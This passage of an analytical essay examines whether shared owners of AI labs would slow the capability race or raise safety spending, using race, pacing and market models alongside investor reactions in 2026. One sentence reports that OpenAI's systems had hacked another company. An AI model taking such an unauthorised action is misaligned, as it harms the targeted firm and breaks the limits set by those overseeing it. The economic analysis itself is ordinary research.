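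A small λ changes the labs' spending far more than it changes the risk. At λ = 0.06, the labs cut capability research by almost half, but the risk falls by only about eight points. Computing power keeps growing while a lab holds back, so halving the research share delays the finish by about four months, from 18 months to 22.1.

A λ of 0.2 at all three labs has about the same effect as removing one of them. With two labs, Gan's racing hurdle is 5.0%, and the labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, take 27.7 months and run a 53% risk. A fourth lab would raise the hurdle to 10.6%, and a λ of about 0.07 at all four would return it to its level with three full rivals.

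If control equals ownership, Anthropic puts a weight of roughly 0.22 on OpenAI's profit, by a rough estimate, which is close to a λ of 0.2. If control follows votes, the weight is near zero. In the scenario with a 25% risk, a λ of 0.2 would lower the hurdle from 1.7% to about 1.1%.

### Labs outside the overlap

The formula assumes that the same owners hold shares in every lab and have the same influence over each. But founders control some labs, and the Chinese developers do not share the US labs' large owners.

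Suppose shared owners control just one of three labs and slow it to the joint pace. Gan finds that the other two would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction if all three slowed to that pace. With milder restraint, one lab acting alone achieves only a slightly larger fraction of the full reduction. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, roughly the level that λ = 0.2 produces when it applies to every lab, the risk is 68%. If all three do, it is 52%. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab, and the White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed.

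The extended formula can also cover a partial overlap. If a lab shares owners with k of its rivals and not with the others, its hurdle in a level race is

$$V = \frac{Nr + \kappa\pi(N-1-\lambda k)}{1+\lambda k}$$

If two of three labs have shared owners and a λ of 0.2 towards each other, their hurdle is 6.25% instead of 4.82%, while the third lab's stays at 8.25%. Even if the same people owned the first two labs completely (λ = 1), their hurdle would be 2.25%, nine times the joint hurdle, because they would still be competing with the third lab for the prize. These figures apply while the labs are level. If the first two fell behind, their chances of winning the prize would change, and so would their hurdles.

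The outside lab might slow down as well. When its rivals hold back, it becomes more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and less room to improve its odds. But if the prize is small compared with what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins, a better position in the contest can make extra speed more attractive. In Gan's model with N labs, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is less. The main scenario is exactly on this boundary, with three labs and a prize worth three times what each lab keeps, so the direction of the response depends on whether the prize is assumed to be larger or smaller than that.

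Shared owners may also have no effect at first in a very intense race. With four full rivals, Gan's labs already use 95% of their computing power for capability research, which is the maximum because 5% must go to safety. They would use more if they could, so a slightly lower hurdle might not change their choice.

### When one lab's restraint removes no danger

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down makes its own systems safer and so reduces the danger for everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a later stage, when a powerful system is ready to deploy and a rival will deploy its own if the first player waits. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability q the system is safe and produces a value G, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

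$$\text{Leader: } (1-S)qG - (1-q)D - I \qquad\quad \text{Follower: } SqG - (1-q)D$$

Each player wants to go first once leading is worth more than following. The catastrophe term (1 − q)D is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels. The players therefore deploy when G reaches I/[(1 − 2S)q], however large D is.

With the invented figures I = 10, q = 0.8, D = 100 and nothing for the follower, the players deploy once G reaches 12.5. The leader expects a loss at that point, because it needs a G of 37.5 to break even after counting its own share of the risk. The two players together need a G of 62.5 to break even. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

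Tan does not include shared owners, but they are simple to add. If L is the leader's payoff, F is the follower's, and each lab puts weight λ on its rival's profit, then leading is worth L + λF and following is worth F + λL. The difference is (1 − λ)(L − F), which changes sign at the same point for any λ below 1. In the example, labs with a λ of 0.5 or 0.9 would still deploy at 12.5. They would wait until 62.5 only if λ were 1.

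Sharing the prize does work in Tan's model. If the follower received 40% of G, the players in the example would wait until 62.5. Common ownership has a different effect because an owner of both labs bears part of the leader's cost and receives part of its prize. A windfall clause, in which developers promise to share very large profits from AI, splits only the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that when no lab is clearly ahead, such a clause can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off. Firms would need to trust one another to honour it.

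Common ownership could even worsen the race Tan describes. Suppose a lab believes its own system is safer than its rival's, so it expects that deploying first would lower the risk of catastrophe for both labs. With shared owners, it also gives weight to the lower risk for its rival, which strengthens its safety argument for hurrying by a factor of 1 + λ. Tan notes that leaders of several AI companies have justified their speed with this kind of belief. If both labs believe they are the safer one, shared owners give each of them another reason to deploy first.

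The two models give different results because waiting can make people safer in Gan's model but not in Tan's. Shared owners therefore have more effect during the months or years of development than in the last days before a launch. Even in those last days, a lab with a λ close to 1 gains very little from being first, so a small drawback to rushing could be enough to stop it.

### Pacing without an agreement

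In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it. Real labs can watch each other and hold back for as long as their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any moment to anything between 0 and 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's capability increases.

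The outcome depends on the effective hazard, h, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make nonstop racing worth as much to a firm as it is under the changing risk the firm faces. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1.

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example, firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If h is between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, which is 1, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace.
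- If h is above 1, pacing can last and nonstop racing cannot, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

In the middle range, the threat that both firms will race permanently if either speeds up is enough to keep them developing at a safe speed. The firms sign no agreement, so this is a tacit understanding and, in antitrust terms, a coordinated effect.

The threat works less well when labs can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a system internally and deploying it where the rival can see it. A firm that breaks away can use the delay to build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. It fails in the low range and holds in the high range regardless of the delay. Outside evaluators who track a lab's internal models would shorten the delay, so Fudenberg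 and Koh expect them to make pacing easier to sustain.

Their firms have no shared owners either. Shared owners would reduce a lab's gain from breaking away, because it would be taking profits from a rival whose profits it partly values. The labs could then keep pacing despite a longer delay. But shared owners would also weaken the threat of retaliation, because racing in response harms the rival and adds to the danger, and a lab with shared owners cares more about both. A lab that expects only a mild response has less to fear from breaking away.

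Suppose, using invented payoffs, that two labs each earn 10 a year if both pace and 6 if both race. If only one races, it earns 16 and the other earns nothing. A lab that breaks away gains 6 in the first year but loses 4 in every later year, because its rival then races too. Full rivals keep pacing if they value a dollar next year at 60 cents or more today, after allowing for the chance that a catastrophe wipes it out.

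With λ = 0.2, the requirement drops to about 45 cents, so pacing becomes easier to sustain. If shared owners also make the retaliation gentler, so that both labs earn 9 instead of 6 after a breakdown, the requirement rises to about 77 cents. Pacing is then harder to sustain than between full rivals, although the labs would do less damage if it failed.

Askell and colleagues list conditions under which AI companies are more likely to cooperate, and common ownership helps with two of them. It reduces what a company can gain by exploiting its rivals' restraint. It also reduces what a company can lose by holding back when its rivals don't, since its owners also hold part of the lab that pulls ahead. Trust is also on the list, but two labs with the same owners can still suspect each other of hiding a faster model.

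A shared investor who follows both labs might ease that suspicion by passing on what it learns, but more information is not always safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling two fully hostile teams each other's capability raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when μ = 1, because teams that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that information can raise or lower the danger, since teams that discover they are far apart may compete less. In these models, each team makes a single choice and cannot respond to a rival that breaks away. Openness helps Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep pacing because they can respond.

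Shared owners would sometimes want the labs to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's low range, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, even after allowing for the risk of disaster. An investor with equal stakes in the two would therefore earn more from the race as well.

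## Would shared owners want a safer race, or only a more profitable one?

A shared owner could want slower progress in capabilities, more spending on safety, or higher prices. Weaker competition can bring higher prices without the other two. Two labs that stopped undercutting each other could raise their subscription fees while training new models at the same speed and keeping their safety budgets unchanged. They might even develop models faster, because the extra revenue would pay for more computing power.

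Progress can also slow down without any new spending on safety. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, some investors saw a way to earn more, for reasons that did not depend on AI being dangerous. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) reports that Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund manager Global X, argued that a slower pace would help companies shift from building infrastructure to making money from it. Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) reports that HSBC's Max Kettner also thought a slower buildout could eventually help AI companies' profits.

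An owner with this motive could still make the race safer. In Gan's model, extra months reduce the risk whatever the reason for the delay, as long as safety knowledge keeps growing. But the owner might stop supporting the delay once the existing data centers had paid for themselves, and would have no reason to spend the savings on safety research.

Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the labs' proposals self-serving because slowing down benefits incumbents. An investor with shares in all the incumbents would benefit too.

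### How one lab's accident affects the others

The main reason to expect shared owners to want safety is that an accident at one lab can cost the others money, through new restrictions or lost trust, and can directly damage other companies in the owners' portfolios. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, report that worries about AI safety spread after details emerged of how OpenAI's systems had hacked another company. Amodei then proposed independent auditors for all the labs, including his own.

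An accident can also send customers to a rival, which partly compensates an investor who owns both labs. Suppose an accident costs lab A $10 billion in profit, $4 billion of which goes to lab B as customers switch. New restrictions then cost B $6 billion. An investor with 10% of each lab loses $1.2 billion, while an investor with 10% of A alone loses $1 billion. If the restrictions cost B only $1 billion, the investor with both stakes loses $0.7 billion and has less reason to pay for precautions at A than the investor who owns only A.

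Shared ownership therefore strengthens owners' wish for safety only if an accident at one lab costs its rivals more than they gain by taking its customers. A catastrophe would probably meet this condition, because no lab gains customers if the market collapses. Smaller accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, may not.

### Competing on safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies these smaller accidents. One lab sells access to a model to several competing companies, for example travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays the fine or loses its good name, and the lab does not. The model has four steps:

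1. The lab decides how much safety training data to collect.
2. Each company bargains with the lab over the fee for access.
3. Each company adds safety data of its own, which improves only its own version of the model.
4. The companies decide how much to sell, and prices fall as total sales rise.

A company's cost per unit of sales is $a + b/n^{\beta}$, where n is the effective amount of safety data and b is the size of the accident costs that data can reduce. β measures how quickly those accident costs fall as n grows, and a covers the company's other costs.

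A company with safer AI has lower costs, so it sells more and takes business from its rivals. The company counts all of that business as a gain, but for the industry much of it only moves from one company to another. Competing companies therefore buy more safety than would maximise their combined profit. If A is the amount by which a company's profit falls when its unit cost rises, and d is the price of safety data, the company wants a total of

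$$n = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{d}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

To maximise the industry's profit, the companies would use the same formula with an A that is smaller because it subtracts what rivals gain when one company's costs rise. With m companies and product similarity γ (from 0 to 1), the smaller A is $(2-\gamma)/(2+\gamma(m-2))$ times the original, or about 0.43 times for three companies with γ = 0.8.

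Tsoy does not discuss shared owners, but the profit weight λ can be added at the third step. A company that values its rivals' profits multiplies A by

$$1 - \lambda\,\frac{\gamma(m-1)}{2+\gamma(m-2)}$$

The table uses the same three companies and sets β to 1, so doubling the safety data halves the accident costs that the data can reduce. Only the way the companies choose safety changes, and they still compete on sales as before.

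| Profit weight λ | Safety data, compared with full rivals | Reducible accident costs per sale, compared with full rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 106% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 118% |
| 1 | 65% | 153% |

A common owner of Tsoy's companies would want less safety than full rivals choose, whereas a common owner of Gan's labs would want more. The main reason is that an accident in Tsoy's model helps the rivals of the company that caused it, while a catastrophe in Gan's model ruins every lab. Tsoy also assumes that safety data costs money but never delays a product or makes it less useful, whereas precautions in the race models slow development. Tsoy's companies have no large prize to win, because Tsoy assumes that none of them can use AI to drive its competitors out of the market. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

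The same investor could therefore want labs to spend less on preventing bad advice and more on preventing a catastrophe.

In Tsoy's model, adding competitors does not always make products safer, because each company then sells less, gains less from lower costs, and so wants less safety data. The result concerns competition among a lab's customers. When Tsoy allows for several labs, competition between them lowers their fees but does not change spending on safety. The argument fits OpenAI and Anthropic best where they sell finished products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and risk their own reputations.

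A lab that supplies other companies may spend too little on safety even by the standard of industry profit. It pays the full cost of its safety work, but its fees bring in only part of what its customers gain. Suppose it charges subscriptions that capture half of that gain, and its customers also add safety data of their own. If the benefit of the lab's data to customers grows with the square root of the amount, the lab will collect about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit.

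An index fund that owned both the lab and its customers would want the lab to collect more data. But the customers would respond by cutting their own collection by the same amount, until they collected none. Up to that point, the total would not change, and the fund would save money without making the products safer.

### Losses that owners leave out

Even an owner of every lab counts only the losses to its own portfolio. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, make this explicit by modeling asset managers who earn a small percentage of the money they manage and so care about the value of the companies they hold. The people whose savings are in the funds also want to stay alive and keep their jobs, but a manager's fees do not reflect those wishes.

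Suppose an accident would cost the labs' shareholders $200 billion and everyone else $1.8 trillion. A single owner of all the labs would take only a tenth of the harm into account. Liability could raise that share. In Tsoy's model, heavier fines increase spending on safety, though they also reduce profits and may slow AI adoption. Moving existing liability from a lab's customers to the lab changes nothing, because the lab recovers the cost by charging customers higher fees.

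Many investors also own the companies that supply the labs. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%, which cut its market value by $177 billion, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, lost 7.3%. Rising oil prices and expectations that the US central bank would raise interest rates may have contributed to the falls.

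The Big Three's average stake in S&P 500 companies was 21% in 2017. If they own that share of Nvidia, their clients lost about $37 billion on Nvidia that day. By the earlier rough estimate, the same funds had an indirect claim on 6% of Anthropic, worth about $58 billion at the $965 billion valuation from its May funding round. On these estimates, a small fall in Nvidia's share price cost the funds' clients an amount equal to almost two thirds of their whole interest in Anthropic.

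Cloud companies have mixed interests because they sell computing power to the labs but also pay for the data centers. Microsoft and Alphabet rose that day, along with Meta. Roytburg (2026) suggests in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were separating companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. Amazon fell by more than 2% at one point, according to Mint's *US market crash*.

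Some companies in a broad portfolio profit from dangerous AI, as long as the danger stays limited. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that shares in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, jumped nearly 14% on the same day. CrowdStrike's chief executive argued that existing models could already behave dangerously, whether or not the labs slowed down.

When an investor plans to sell also matters. A venture fund that plans to sell soon after a lab's stock-market listing bears the risk of a disaster only until it sells, after which the buyer bears it. If buyers judged that later risk correctly, they would pay less for shares in a reckless lab, so the fund would have a reason to care about it. If they underestimated it, the fund would gain from hasty releases that raised the share price before it sold. An index fund usually holds shares for as long as they remain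 in the index, so it cannot pass the later risk to a buyer.

A promise to slow down may also cost a lab sales just before it goes public. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that such pledges worried some of the two labs' customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it needed to focus on safety.

### Owners of the whole market

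Index funds own shares in both airlines and the companies that buy plane tickets. They also own shares in many of the companies that buy AI, so they may want it sooner and cheaper. Barbara Novick of BlackRock argued in 2019 that broadly diversified investors "own the whole market and do not benefit from lessened competition". BlackRock had an interest in making this argument because it had been accused of weakening competition, but a theory by Azar and Vives partly supports her.

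When an industry produces more, its prices fall relative to other prices, and companies elsewhere in the economy benefit. A firm whose owners also hold those companies has a reason to expand. Azar and Vives therefore use two profit weights. One, $\lambda_{in}$, is the average weight on rivals in the same industry, and the other, $\lambda_{out}$, is the average weight on firms in other industries. For a firm with market share s in an industry that makes up a small part of the economy, the markup, or the part of the price above cost, is

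$$\frac{1}{\theta}\left(s + (1-s)\lambda_{in} - \lambda_{out}\right)$$

where θ measures how readily consumers switch between the products of different industries. Take two firms of equal size and a θ of 3. With no shared owners, the markup is about 17% of the price. If $\lambda_{in}$ rises to 0.5 and $\lambda_{out}$ stays at zero, it rises to 25%. If both weights are 0.5, it falls to about 8%. Investors who own only the labs would want higher prices, whereas investors who own everything would want lower ones.

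Azar and Vives test this with US airline fares from 2001 to 2019. Each of their more than 1.5 million observations is one airline's average fare on one route in one quarter, and they compare changes in ownership with changes in fares for the same airline on the same route. In their main estimate, fares are about 1.6% higher for each 0.1 rise in the weight on other airlines and about 1.4% lower for each 0.1 rise in the weight on companies outside the industry. At the average weights (0.41 on other airlines and 0.34 on outside companies), the two effects nearly cancel, leaving fares about 1.6% higher than with no common ownership.

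Azar and Vives also conclude that the Big Three's holdings are associated with lower fares overall. They estimate this for many routes, but the result is less clear on average, because multiplying their estimated effects by the Big Three's average contribution to each weight gives fares about 1% higher. The two weights also tend to rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When they use only ownership changes caused by mergers between financial institutions, both effects keep their direction and become several times larger. Other economists dispute whether common ownership affects fares at all.

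An owner of the whole market would have the most to lose from an AI catastrophe, although the theory suggests it would also want labs to expand and charge less, which seems to count against pacing. In Gan's main scenario, a joint owner of the labs delays another month if doing so cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. If a catastrophe would wipe out the owner's whole portfolio, and getting AI a month earlier would raise the portfolio's value by 0.5%, the threshold would rise to 0.75 points, still far below the 8.25 points at which racing labs stop speeding up.

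An owner of the whole market who believed Gan's main scenario would still want a much slower race. But an owner who thought a month's delay reduced the hazard by less than 0.75 points would want labs to hurry. The owner's beliefs about the danger may therefore matter more than the exact mix of shares.

### Oil companies and carbon targets

Carbon emissions offer a comparison, because most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company that causes it, though some falls on other companies in a broad portfolio. Azar and Vives cite Condon (2020) on how common owners successfully lobbied oil companies to adopt targets for reducing emissions. Shekita (2022) includes this case in a collection of thirty documented cases in which common owners influenced companies.

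These cases suggest that owners sometimes ask a company to limit harm to others, even at some cost to its profits. They don't show how much the owners achieved, because a company can set a target and then miss it, and oil companies were also under pressure from governments and campaigners. They also don't show how often owners stayed silent, because they include only owners who intervened.

Comparing companies by their emissions or social-responsibility ratings would not settle whether big investors cause the differences between them. Large, closely watched companies may attract big investors and also adopt responsible policies for their own reasons, and some funds may choose companies because they already have good ratings.

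The comparison between climate and AI is also imperfect because investors can base estimates of climate damage on decades of measurements. An investor who asks an AI lab to give up revenue to prevent a catastrophe has to rely on forecasts of something that has never happened, and will find it harder to justify the lost revenue to clients.

### What investors have said about pace

Few investors with stakes in several labs appear to have spoken publicly about the pace of AI development. The clearest statements come from the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia, which both own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic but have much larger businesses of their own.

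Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for "deliberate pacing" and supported independent auditors. He also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster and opposed leaving control to a handful of companies. His position fits the interests of a shared owner, but also those of a company that pays for data centers and competes with the labs.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed a slowdown. When President Trump told him by phone that the slowdown argument helped China, Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir", Asianet Newsable reports. He also called the choice between rapid innovation and safety a false one. Nvidia's estimated 2.6% stake in Anthropic was worth about $25 billion at the May valuation, and Nvidia lost seven times that amount in market value on 14 September. In August, its forecast of roughly 70% revenue growth had added $442 billion to its market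 value in a single day. Nvidia depends so heavily on chip sales that its stakes in the labs give it little reason to favor a slower race.

Joe Lonsdale, the founder of the investment firm 8VC, said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic. But he called the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting "very dangerous", because they could create an oligopoly with control over public policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). An oligopoly that included Anthropic would probably raise the value of his shares, so his stake in the company does not explain his opposition.

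Investors and analysts who commented on Amodei's essay mostly discussed whether a slowdown would happen and what it would do to returns. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management compared the proposal to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200, and predicted that competition would keep the labs from slowing much. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, doubted that the rest of the industry would accept the current ranking of companies and slow down. Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, said investors would ask whether greater safety meant less capital spending. None of them asked the labs to do more about safety, though Nadella did support auditors.

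## How could shared owners influence what labs do?

Shareholders elect directors, vote on executives' pay and on mergers, and sometimes talk to managers. Managers decide almost everything else, so a shareholder can't order a lab to delay a model. An owner of several labs who wanted a safer race would have to seek it through votes, conversations with managers, or the labs' need to raise more money. Economists also describe ways shared owners could weaken competition without asking managers for anything.

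### Votes

In 2015, the investor Nelson Peltz started a proxy fight at the chemical company DuPont, asking shareholders to elect his candidates to the board in place of management's. He reportedly did so because he wanted DuPont's revenue to grow faster. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which also held shares in DuPont's competitors, voted against him. He lost, and DuPont's managers kept control of its strategy.

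Ederer and Tecu cite this vote as one that matched the Big Three's interests in other companies, since faster growth at DuPont would presumably have taken sales from its competitors. But the three managers may have thought Peltz's plan was bad for DuPont, in which case an investor with no shares in its competitors would have voted the same way.

The evidence from mergers is clearer. Hemphill and Kahan's *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership* cites research showing that mutual funds were more likely to support a merger that lost money for the buyer's shareholders if the funds also owned shares in the company being bought. When the pharmacy company CVS merged with Caremark, Vanguard's funds voted differently depending on their stakes in the two companies.

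Shareholders can't easily use their votes to press for safety, because they can only choose among the options on the ballot. Most directors run unopposed, and Hemphill and Kahan see no evidence that these candidates represent a particular competitive strategy. At Anthropic and Meta, the founders can outvote everyone else. Index managers' votes carry more weight at Microsoft and Amazon, but those votes affect OpenAI and Anthropic only indirectly.

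### Meetings and public appeals

Large investors often talk to companies. BlackRock alone reported 2,050 such engagements with 1,458 companies in 2019. Few details become public, so *Interventions by Common Owners* (Shekita, 2021) used news coverage, regulatory proceedings and investors' own reports to identify thirty cases in which common owners had intervened through meetings or public statements, executive pay, or votes.

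The clearest case is SoftBank, which bought 15% of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017 and added two members to Uber's board. SoftBank was also the largest shareholder in Grab, which was competing with Uber in Southeast Asia. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, wanted the ride-hailing companies in its portfolio to stop wasting money fighting each other. In March 2018, Uber sold its business in the region to Grab for 27.5% of Grab's shares. Son later took part in talks about merging Grab with Gojek, its remaining competitor.

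In the Uber deal, SoftBank had large stakes, board seats and a founder with a clear goal. It now owns about 13% of OpenAI, but would need a comparable stake in another lab to have the same motive. The deal also ended a contest by removing a competitor, which is quite different from persuading two labs to keep competing, but more carefully.

A case from the COVID-19 pandemic is closer to a safety request. Common owners publicly told drug companies to work with their rivals, stop enforcing patents and put competition aside. Governments and the public also wanted a quick response, so it is hard to tell how much the owners' appeal changed. In another of Shekita's cases, common owners had a less public-spirited aim and used meetings to tell biotech executives to better defend their drug prices.

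Some reported interventions may not come from common owners. Supporters of the theory point to airlines' earnings calls, in which speakers urged the companies to cut capacity. Hemphill and Kahan reply that the speakers in the calls cited by an earlier study appear to have been brokerage analysts. In a sample of 57,584 earnings calls across many industries, BlackRock's analysts took part in only 173 and Fidelity's in 74. An investor who owned just one airline might also want it to cut capacity if it was flying too many empty seats.

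### Executive pay

Owners might soften competition by leaving managers with little to gain from success. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2022), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, model how this could happen without anybody mentioning competition:

1. Owners decide how strongly the chief executive's pay depends on the firm's performance.
2. Stronger performance pay leads the executive to work harder at making the firm more productive, which lowers its costs.
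3. Middle managers, who know only their costs and the demand for their products, respond to lower costs by cutting prices.
4. The lower prices take profit from the firm's rivals, so an owner of several firms wants weaker performance pay than an owner of just one.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a $5 million bonus plan leads an executive to make savings that raise the firm's profit by $10 million before the bonus is paid. The firm then lowers its prices, which costs a rival $6 million. An investor with 10% of the firm gains $0.5 million from the plan, but an investor with 10% of both firms loses $0.1 million. The firm would reject the plan if λ, the weight it gives to a dollar of the rival's profit relative to a dollar of its own, were above about 0.83.

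Weak performance pay can affect prices even if the executive and the middle managers do not know who owns the firm. This answers a common objection, that the people who set prices do not know which other shares their investors hold. Weak performance pay can also raise prices by letting costs rise, so a study that measures only the gap between price and cost could miss the effect.

Antón and colleagues used data on US companies to test the prediction about pay. They measured how much a chief executive's wealth changes with the firm's performance. They found that this link was 10.5% weaker at firms at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at firms at the 25th. If a given improvement in performance would earn the chief executive of a firm at the 25th percentile $1 million, it would earn a similar executive at the 75th about $895,000.

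That pattern alone does not show that common ownership weakens pay incentives, so Antón and colleagues also studied what happened when a company joined the S&P 500. Funds that track the index had to buy more of its shares. Its competitors already in the index kept the same owners, but those owners now held more of a rival. The competitors' chief executives' pay then depended less on performance, and the change grew over time.

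Hemphill and Kahan, writing about earlier versions of this research, doubted that pay was an effective tool. Weak incentives make managers less diligent in general, even about finding savings that would not hurt any rival, so a common owner may lose more than it gains. Other studies had reached conflicting results. The data also left out founders and other large individual shareholders, who often matter most. In a survey of 375 listed companies in 1995, an individual was the largest owner of 52% of them, with an average stake of 32%.

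They also suspected that mutual funds might neglect pay because they earn little from intervening, whether or not they own competitors. The S&P 500 test partly addresses this concern, because the firm's shareholders stay the same while their stakes in its rival grow. The test doesn't show who weakened the executives' incentives, or why.

Pay probably matters less at AI labs that founders run. Each of Anthropic's founders owns shares worth about $20 billion at its public offering price, and a bonus plan could do little to weaken the incentive those shares give them. Bonuses could have more effect at Microsoft or Alphabet, where hired executives run the company.

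### Doing nothing

Shared owners might weaken competition by staying silent, even if they don't change anyone's pay. Schmalz argues that nobody then pushes the firm to compete. This argument assumes that managers prefer a quiet life and compete hard only under pressure.

The theory is hard to test because an owner's silence leaves little evidence. Hemphill and Kahan argue that most studies measure the wrong thing. When a common owner buys out thousands of small shareholders, the usual measures of common ownership rise, but managers face no less pressure than before, because the small shareholders never pushed them. A better test would check whether a firm has lost a large owner with no shares in its rivals.

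The leading labs still have owners with no stake in a rival, including the venture funds that back only OpenAI or only Anthropic. These funds have a strong reason to complain if their lab falls behind, as do founders who want to win.

### What an index manager can do, and what it would gain

Hemphill and Kahan mainly argue that index managers are badly placed to steer particular business decisions. An index manager that wanted one of two labs to delay a release would have to work out that the release would hurt its portfolio, tell the lab's executives, persuade them to act against their own company's interest, and check that they had done it. The staff who vote on shares rarely know enough about the business, and managers such as Vanguard and State Street employ few analysts who do. An attempt would also involve many people, some with reasons to tell a journalist or a regulator, so the lack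 of direct evidence is some reason to doubt that such schemes exist.

The manager would also gain very little. The average US stock index fund charged 0.09% a year in 2016, so raising the value of clients' shares by $1 billion would bring in about $900,000 a year in fees.

A manager may lose fees when its clients gain overall. Primecap, an investment firm, managed 6.3% of United's shares and 5.2% of Alaska Air's in 2016. If it had persuaded United to give up $500 million in value so that Alaska gained $700 million, its clients' holdings would have gained about $5 million overall. But most of its Alaska shares were in a fund that paid lower fees, so Primecap's own income would have fallen by about $10,000 a year. Some clients would also have lost money, and a manager has a separate legal duty to each of its funds.

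Hemphill and Kahan find one strategy, selective omission, more plausible. A common owner pushes for changes that help both the firm and the rest of its portfolio, and stays silent about those that would help the firm but hurt a rival. Its analysts might suggest ways to save money but never mention a price cut that would win customers from another company they follow. Every suggestion helps the firm, so nobody has a reason to object. The table gives their ratings for shared institutional investors.

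| What the investor does | Would it work? | Could investors do it? | Legal and reputational risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves managers alone in general | Mostly not | Yes | Very low |
| Actively weakens managers' incentives in general | Mostly not | In some ways | Low |
| Presses a firm to hold back on a particular decision | Maybe | Very difficult | High |
| Stays silent only where the firm's gain would hurt a rival (selective omission) | Maybe | Yes, with difficulty | Low |

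Gilje, Gormley and Levit (2019), in *Who’s Paying Attention?*, raise a different doubt, which is that a manager has no reason to please an investor who isn't watching. In their measure, each shared investor's effect on firm i is the product of the investor's stake in firm i, its stake in the rival j, and the probability $g_{is}$ that it notices whether firm i's managers have helped its portfolio:

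$$\sum_s \beta_{is}\,g_{is}\,\beta_{js}$$

Gilje and colleagues' measure is the numerator of the formula for λ with investor attention added, if control equals ownership. Between 1980 and 2012, the average incentive to consider another firm's interests rose by 2,937%, assuming every investor paid full attention. Assuming limited attention, it rose by between 162% and 1,301%, depending on how they modeled attention.

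Larger investors do not always have more influence. Suppose two asset managers each hold 3% of two competing firms, and each notices what the firms do 40% of the time. If they merge, the combined manager holds 6% of both firms, but it has less influence than the two had together if it notices less than 20% of the time. Gilje and colleagues estimate that BlackRock's 2009 merger with Barclays Global Investors would have weakened incentives for 39% to 56% of firm pairs.

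Investors who don't follow a firm closely still vote, often on the advice of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises about 70% of institutional investors. Ederer and Tecu cite a 2024 study by Forsbacka which found that ISS was more likely to support mergers and oppose pay tied to performance at firms with more common ownership. If ISS does this to serve its clients' wider portfolios, common ownership may soften competition even when those clients don't watch each firm.

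These doubts are weaker for AI labs than for airlines. Investors pay more attention to companies that make up a larger part of their portfolios, and Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion when it listed. A catastrophe would also reduce an index manager's fees across every industry. Suppose a manager charges 0.09% a year on $10 trillion, and its pressure on the labs lowers by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would halve the value of its holdings. Its expected fees would be $45 million a year higher. That is a far stronger incentive than Primecap's, provided that the manager believes the danger is real and that it can influence the labs.

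### Shared directors

A director who sits on the boards of two competitors learns both companies' plans and can argue for restraint at each. US law largely forbids serving on both boards, but shared directors are still common. Ederer and Tecu report that 16% of companies in the S&P 1500 shared a director with another company in the same industry category in 2016, although companies in the same category do not always compete.

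Gopalan and colleagues found that firms' prices and profit margins rose after the firms began sharing a director with a competitor. Poberejsky found that connected firms developed less similar technologies, which avoids both duplicated research and competition. Eldar and Grennan found that start-ups tend to benefit from sharing a venture investor, mainly because shared directors pass on useful information.

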